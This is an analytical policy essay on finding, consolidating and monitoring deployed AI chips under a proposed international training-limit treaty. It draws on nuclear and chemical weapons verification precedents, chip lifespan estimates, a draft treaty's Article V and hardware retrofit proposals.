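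South Africa was also an unusually easy case. The government wanted the world to believe it and let inspectors go where they asked. It had kept the plant's records, although it had destroyed many documents on weapon design. Even so, the IAEA took until about 2010 to conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken all of it abroad by June 2014, and by January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that the entire declared stock was destroyed. But in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government.

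OPCW specialists had doubted Syria's declaration from the start. Syria amended it more than 15 times as the specialists found samples and documents inconsistent with it. When President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, they had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues they had raised.

The new government let inspectors into sites that Assad had never declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several of them, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Syria had listed 26 locations in 2013, and the OPCW has since said that more than 100 may be linked to the program. Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026), and inspectors also found extensive documentation. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes OPCW director-general Fernando Arias as saying the discovery confirmed his staff's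 assessment since 2014 that the old government had withheld information.

Syria has resumed destroying chemical weapons on a small scale, starting around September 3 (Massoud, 2026, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs as the first such effort since 2014. On November 26 Syria's state news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). The OPCW's governing council ordered monthly progress reports in September 2013, and the OPCW was still issuing them more than 12 years later (OPCW, 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*).

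Libya followed the same pattern. It declared its chemical weapons in 2004, but after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities found several hundred mustard gas shells he had not declared. In Iraq, too, the largest disclosures came after an insider left. Inspectors in all three countries had good reasons for suspicion but could not resolve their suspicions while the people who had hidden the weapons were still in charge.

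### Why a list is easier to check than its gaps

Inspectors checking a declaration start with a list of items and places. They can pick a random sample from it, as with return requests for chips, and use the result to estimate how wrong the list could be.

Sampling the list reveals nothing about items that are not on it. For those, inspectors have to search elsewhere, and finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would probably have found something:

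chance that something is still hidden = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Here p is the chance, before the search, that the holder has hidden something, and d is the chance that the search would find it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30 percent chance of a hidden stock, and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 50 percent chance of finding such a stock, the chance that one exists falls to about 18 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance, the figure falls to about 4 percent. Getting below 1 percent would take a search with a nearly 98 percent chance of finding the stock.

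Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older IAEA system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After inspectors learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb, governments gave the agency more access to suspect sites. Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version of each kind of verification system. But these systems faced at most a few known attempts to cheat, and a successful attempt would not be on record.

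An independent total makes the problem much smaller. South Africa's inspectors could calculate how much HEU ought to exist, while the OPCW had no comparable figure for Syria that did not depend on Syrian records. AI chips are closer to the South African case, because their few factories know how many they shipped. The main memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, could provide a second check, since each model of chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks. The sum would be:

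unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips certified destroyed

Chips don't leave residue in pipes as uranium does, so this sum should have much smaller errors than a uranium balance. As with a registry, the problem is the chips that owners have already thrown away. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 450,000 chips in a stock of 20 million would fail in five years. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took about as many, 466,000, in 2024 and 2025, so uncertified scrap could hide a smuggling operation of that size.

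### How long AI chips last

A planner who cannot find the remaining chips may hope that they will wear out. People disagree about how long that would take, partly because they use "life" to mean three things: how long a chip works, how long it earns more than it costs to run, and how many years its owner spreads its cost over in the accounts.

*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, gives one of the shortest estimates, a useful life of one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who said that chips at 60 to 70 percent utilization survive one to two years, and three at most. The investor and blogger Tunguz repeats the architect's estimate and adds that chips failed at a rate of 9 percent a year during Meta's training of Llama 3.

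The 9 percent figure probably overstates how many chips died. Meta attributed 220 of the 419 interruptions in that 54-day run to faulty processors or their memory. Scaled up to a year, that comes to 9 percent of the 16,384 chips, which is probably where the figure comes from. But a chip that causes an interruption may need only a restart or a reset. The study of the American supercomputing center counted replacements instead and found a rate 20 times lower.

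Older chips also stay in use longer than three years. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's K80, a chip launched in 2014, until 2023. A100s, which went on sale in 2020, are still plentiful.

The accounting dispute is over how many years companies should spread the cost of a chip. A company that buys a chip for $31,000 and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of about $5,200 a year. Over three years, it would record about $10,300 a year and a lower profit. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry called stretching these schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era," as quoted by Fortune (2025). He estimated that large technology companies would understate the expense by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' schedules of four to six years match how long the chips last in practice, according to National Law Review. Neither is neutral, since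 Burry had disclosed bets against Nvidia and Nvidia sells the chips.

The companies disagree. In 2025 Amazon shortened the schedule for some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own. SiliconANGLE describes six years as the emerging standard and estimates that moving older chips from training to lighter work can extend their life two to three times. Rental prices support the longer estimates for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30 percent this year, though a surplus had appeared by late November.

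For a retrieval, only the working life matters, because a chip that an accountant has written off can still train a model. Writing a chip off may even make it harder to trace, since the owner then has less reason to keep track of it. If the failure rate stays constant, the share still working is:

share working after t years = (1 − yearly failure rate) ^ t

After five years, 98 percent of chips would still work at the lower failure rate and 62 percent at the higher one. Even at 9 percent a year, 20 million H100s would take about 115 years to dwindle to 390, the number that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Real chips probably fail faster as they age, which would shorten this a good deal. But a chip that sits switched off in a warehouse hardly wears, and even at the 9 percent rate, a developer who wanted 390 working H100s in five years could hide about 630 now.

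### How quickly old chips become a small share

Waiting reduces the share of the world's computing power that old chips supply. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If that continues and nobody retires any chips, today's chips will make up about 30 percent of the total in one year (1 ÷ 3.3) and about 9 percent in two. Epoch AI's estimate ignores wear because its effect is small compared with growth.

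Epoch AI describes the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total capacity but calculated it from the computing power sold each quarter. Total capacity and quarterly sales grow at the same rate only if sales have grown at a constant rate for years, and they have not. New capacity grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's more recent estimate.

The slower rate changes the result. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and the stock had tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were sold in those 12 months. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, about 33 million more will be sold in 2026 and the stock will reach about 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure, 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year, in November 2026. The table shows the 2025 stock's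 remaining share under each assumption if no chips are retired.

| Date | Share if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year | Share if sales grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 30% | 38% |
| End of 2027 | 9% | 15% |
| End of 2028 | 3% | 6% |

A falling share helps when the aim is to keep a rival behind. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Those chips were about 3 percent of the world's stock and, at the slower rate, would be about 0.5 percent by the end of 2027. A company that depended on them would fall further behind competitors with new chips, and spending money to recover them would be harder to justify each year.

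Letting chips age does not help when the aim is to keep anyone from crossing a fixed limit. The chips are as fast as they were when new, so 390 hidden H100s could break the strictest proposed limit as easily in 2028 as in 2025. Growth in the stock of chips also makes the search harder, because a small data center is easier to hide when there are more data centers overall.

A rival falls behind only if it cannot keep buying chips. Epoch AI's central estimates of smuggling rose about 1.7-fold, from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while the world's new computing capacity grew 2.7-fold. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the smuggling figure counts chips rather than computing power, and smugglers were also moving to faster chips. But it suggests that smuggling has not kept pace with lawful sales, and that stopping new shipments would widen the gap more than recovering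 chips already smuggled.

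## Gathering deployed AI chips into monitored sites

A government that wants to enforce a strict limit on training has to find old chips and keep them where inspectors can watch them, rather than wait for them to wear out. Consolidation means gathering scattered items into a few declared and monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control of AI and found only one that would consolidate chips, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Its Article V is the most detailed existing plan for regaining control of chips already in use.

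### What Article V would require

The procedure has five parts:

1. Declare. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government finds every cluster above the 16-chip limit in its territory. It gives the treaty's technical body a register of where the chips are, their type and number, any serial numbers and how they are connected.
2. Gather. By the same date, every such cluster must be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach.
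3. Update. Governments send a corrected register at least every 90 days.
4. Ask before moving. Owners may move chips only after at least 14 days' notice and with the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the transfer.
5. Inspect on challenge. If a government suspects a hidden site, it can ask for an inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours.

The limit applies to memory as well as speed. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s would count as a cluster even though they are only about as fast as five H100s, so the definition covers the older chips that are most useful for training in secret. The treaty would also forbid owners from splitting a cluster or rotating it among sites to stay under the limit.

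Governments would not take ownership of the chips. Large data centers would stay where they are and accept monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center, but they could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The challenge inspections look weaker than the rest. The treaty's governing council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, must approve each one unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

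The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year. If a country had 1,000 plausible buildings and one hidden site, 20 random visits would have a 2 percent chance of finding it, so inspectors would depend on tips. A host could also empty a small site in 24 hours. The 390 H100s that could complete a banned run in a month fit in 49 servers weighing about six tons, or one truckload. The draft lets other members watch the site and search departing vehicles during those 24 hours, but that works only if they are in place before the host learns of the inspection.

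### How quickly the chips would come in

Scher and colleagues give more than one timetable. Article V allows 120 days for everything. In their notes, they suggest a staged alternative, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared and monitored in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. An appendix sets out another sequence that takes two years to reach the smallest clusters.

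| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time a cluster of this size needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Above 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline closely matches the time the smallest cluster in its row would need to break the strictest training limit, so larger clusters in the row could break it before their deadline. A cluster of 900 H100s could complete a banned run in 13 days but would not have to be monitored until day 100. One with 90 H100s could complete five such runs before the end of the second year.

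The 120-day and two-year figures are partly compatible. In the appendix's timeline, owners should have reported all their clusters by about day 100, and the rest of the two years is for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips that nobody reported. On this reading, 120 days is a plausible deadline for declaring the chips but not for physically gathering them.

Starting with the largest sites would quickly cover most of the world's computing power, since five American companies hold about two-thirds of it. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would also give a government planning to cheat more time to hide its smaller clusters.

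### A census, then a retrofit

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a lighter approach to the same chips. It would start with a census based on the chipmakers' records and any lists that governments already keep. The threshold for registration would be low, because a registry costs little and makes it much easier to extend controls later. Owners would then send in some of the registered chips to be retrofitted with a control feature.

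The proposed feature combines a small secure processor, which checks what the AI chip is doing, with a sealed enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or disables the chip if somebody breaks in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how technicians could add the processor to an existing server. They could plug it into a spare expansion slot, or replace the network card, which carries data between servers, with one that inspects the traffic. Other companies might be able to build such a card without much help from Nvidia. However, an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

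Aarne and Petrie expect the census to cover nearly all data center chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them. They accept that no census could prove that a government has no secret data center, since the government could pressure companies to falsify their records. This gap worries them less than it worries Scher and colleagues because they think it is enough to govern the most powerful models of the day, whose developers will usually have far more chips than anyone in hiding. Scher and colleagues want a fixed limit on training, which hidden chips could be used to break even if leading developers had far more, so a census that meets Aarne and Petrie's aim could still be inadequate for theirs.

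Estimates of how long a retrofit would take look closer than they are, because some cover only the fitting and others include development.

| Source | Adding controls to existing chips | Building controls into new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 to 2 years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit | 2 to 5 years, including the time for new chips to replace most old ones |
| Scher and colleagues | 2 to 5 years to develop, then 1 to 2 years to fit if governments already track the chips | 2 to 5 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |
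| Petrie and Aarne | Faster than new chips, with no figure given | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips no longer matter for the most advanced AI |

So a retrofit would take two to three years by the first estimate and three to seven by the second. Scher and colleagues take their development time from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, and wrote a year later that they knew of no significant progress since. They also assume that the chips must resist a capable state that cheats in secret.

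Fitting the new part would be a large job. Twenty million chips would fill 2.5 million eight-chip servers, and if two technicians needed four hours for each server, the work would occupy 10,000 people for a year. But unlike most Pentium owners, AI chip owners would have a reason to cooperate, because a treaty could forbid them to run chips without the new part.

Until the retrofit was ready, inspectors would have to use simpler tools. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends developing seals and camera systems that would reveal tampering with chips already in service. Nuclear inspectors have long used both. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in use worldwide. Sealing every AI server individually would take over 100 times as many seals, so inspectors would probably have to seal racks or whole rooms.

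### Which owners could meet the 120 days

Large cloud companies could almost certainly declare their chips in time, since they already track them by serial number, and they would rarely have to move any. They would have more trouble with the 14-day rule. If about 33 million H100-equivalents are sold in 2026, roughly 90,000 will reach customers every day. Even if they all shipped in full racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, the technical body would have to approve about 550 racks a day. A treaty that capped production would reduce that number.

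Showing what the chips are doing would be even harder. Under the draft, owners must switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether they are being used for banned training. One alternative is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with minor changes to existing equipment, and give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. But 128 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 91 days, so the groups would have to be smaller under the strictest limit. Inspectors could count the chips at the large companies within 120 days, but probably could not verify what all of them were doing.

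Most smaller cloud providers and ordinary companies would declare their chips too, because lawful buyers appear in sellers' records and would not want to break the law over a few servers. But there would not be enough space to gather their chips. Suppose a third of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with smaller or unidentified owners at the end of 2025 were in clusters of under 1,000. Moving them would take about 1.1 gigawatts of spare capacity in other data centers, nearly five times what Google's Nebraska site uses for its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that somebody might have to build the extra capacity, but nobody builds that much in four months. Rural American carriers were still replacing Huawei equipment five years after Congress ordered it. For small clusters, inspectors could instead seal the chips and switch them off until there was room elsewhere.

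A university has little reason to hide its chips, and its government can easily obtain its purchase records, which matters because satellites would miss the site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the smallest site that Clymer's classifier failed to find was labeled a small university cluster. Moving the hardware would be technically easy, since researchers often use it remotely already, but many universities would need money for transport and hosting fees. The government would also have to protect projects under way, because a doctoral student whose chips sat in a warehouse for six months would lose much of a year's work.

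The process would probably fail at its first step for military and intelligence sites, because armed forces may refuse to list any of their computers. Some of their data centers would also exceed the 16-chip limit without doing any AI work. The draft allows lighter checks at such sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Supply records could still help, because a secret program probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. The records would help estimate how many chips a military had bought, but would not show what it used them for.

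Holders of smuggled chips have the strongest reason not to declare them, though the treaty could weaken it. A Chinese company that bought smuggled H200s has broken American rules, but selling the chips is legal in China, so the company might be willing to report them to its own government. The technical body would then pass the register, with its serial numbers, to Washington, which could trace the sellers and punish the buyer. An American promise not to use the register for export cases would remove the fear of punishment, but it would also let smugglers go free.

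Even if 99 percent of the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents reached the monitored sites, the remaining 6,600 would be enough for about 17 separate clusters of 390. Police could look for these chips through repair shops and by posing as buyers, but the search would be slow and would continue long after day 120.

### Objections and replies

Military secrecy is the obstacle most likely to stop the plan, because China and the United States both have sites that they will not open. Barnett, Scher and colleagues reply that the START treaties overcame similar distrust. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 may be a better precedent. Its inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile factories, but they could not go inside. Inspectors at the gate of a military data center could confirm that no chips left and estimate how much power the site used.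 But they could not be sure that nobody inside was training a banned model, and a state that wanted to train one would choose the sites with the lightest checks.

The economic objection is partly that chip owners would lose income. They could still run existing models, which would preserve much of the chips' present value, but only where inspectors could verify the work. On the rental assumptions used earlier, an H100 earns about $15,200 a year after expenses, so switching off 20 million of them for 120 days would cost owners about $100 billion. The larger loss would be the better models that companies had expected to build. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give those up and hurt financial markets, but they think the risk of extinction justifies it.

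Others object that consolidation would concentrate power by giving two governments a veto over how everyone else used their AI chips. Whoever controlled a site could also cut the electricity to all its chips at a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten count this as an advantage for enforcement, but a government could do it to silence a company or a rival state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligent AI could leave one to ten people in control of it. That answer is reasonable for someone who expects such a system soon. But a country outside the governing council would depend on foreigners either way, and the draft lets it take part in the council's debates only if invited.

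There is good reason to doubt that rival states would agree. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept the treaty, and they estimated that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They therefore describe a gradual path in which the two governments first exchange information about their data centers, then test ways of checking each other, and only afterward accept limits. Even exchanging information could draw the same objection Iran made, that an attacker might use such lists to choose targets.

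Finally, many people doubt that the danger justifies these measures. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it records opinions, and nobody can reliably measure the risk. A government that put the risk at one in a thousand would have little reason to accept the treaty's burdens.

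### What governments could do before they decide

Barnett replies to the doubters that governments can keep the option of acting later without deciding now whether the danger is real. He sorts the ways of losing that option by how hard they are to reverse. He rates refusing inspections as reversible, because a state may change its mind. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and adds that spreading them widely might be "effectively irreversible." Better algorithms are almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

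Barnett also thinks hidden facilities would be easier to deal with than scattered chips. A new government could open a secret data center with one order, as Syria's did with undeclared chemical weapons sites. Nobody can give such an order to thousands of small owners in dozens of countries, some of whom no longer have the paperwork. Carmakers had the same trouble recalling Takata airbags after the cars were resold. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows how much spread would be too much.

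The steps he recommends are much cheaper than consolidation. Governments could start by finding out who holds large numbers of chips, which Scher and Thiergart think a registry could do in under a year. The registry would be useful even without a treaty because it would also help with export enforcement. Governments could also persuade small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them, so that new chips went to a few large data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax breaks for universities and startups that place their chips in such centers, or cheap public computing that would make buying unnecessary.

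Renting would make small users more dependent on large cloud companies, which is a drawback even if they pay less. Barnett's proposal for new chips also has a drawback. He would have governments require chips to include a location check that owners cannot turn off, and to work only if they pass it. This is close to the built-in off-switch that foreign buyers already distrust.

Two of the steps mainly require restraint. Governments could avoid stockpiling chips for use after a future ban. They could also keep new AI data centers off sensitive military sites, as Scher and Thiergart advise. This is far easier to do before a data center is built than after it hosts classified work.
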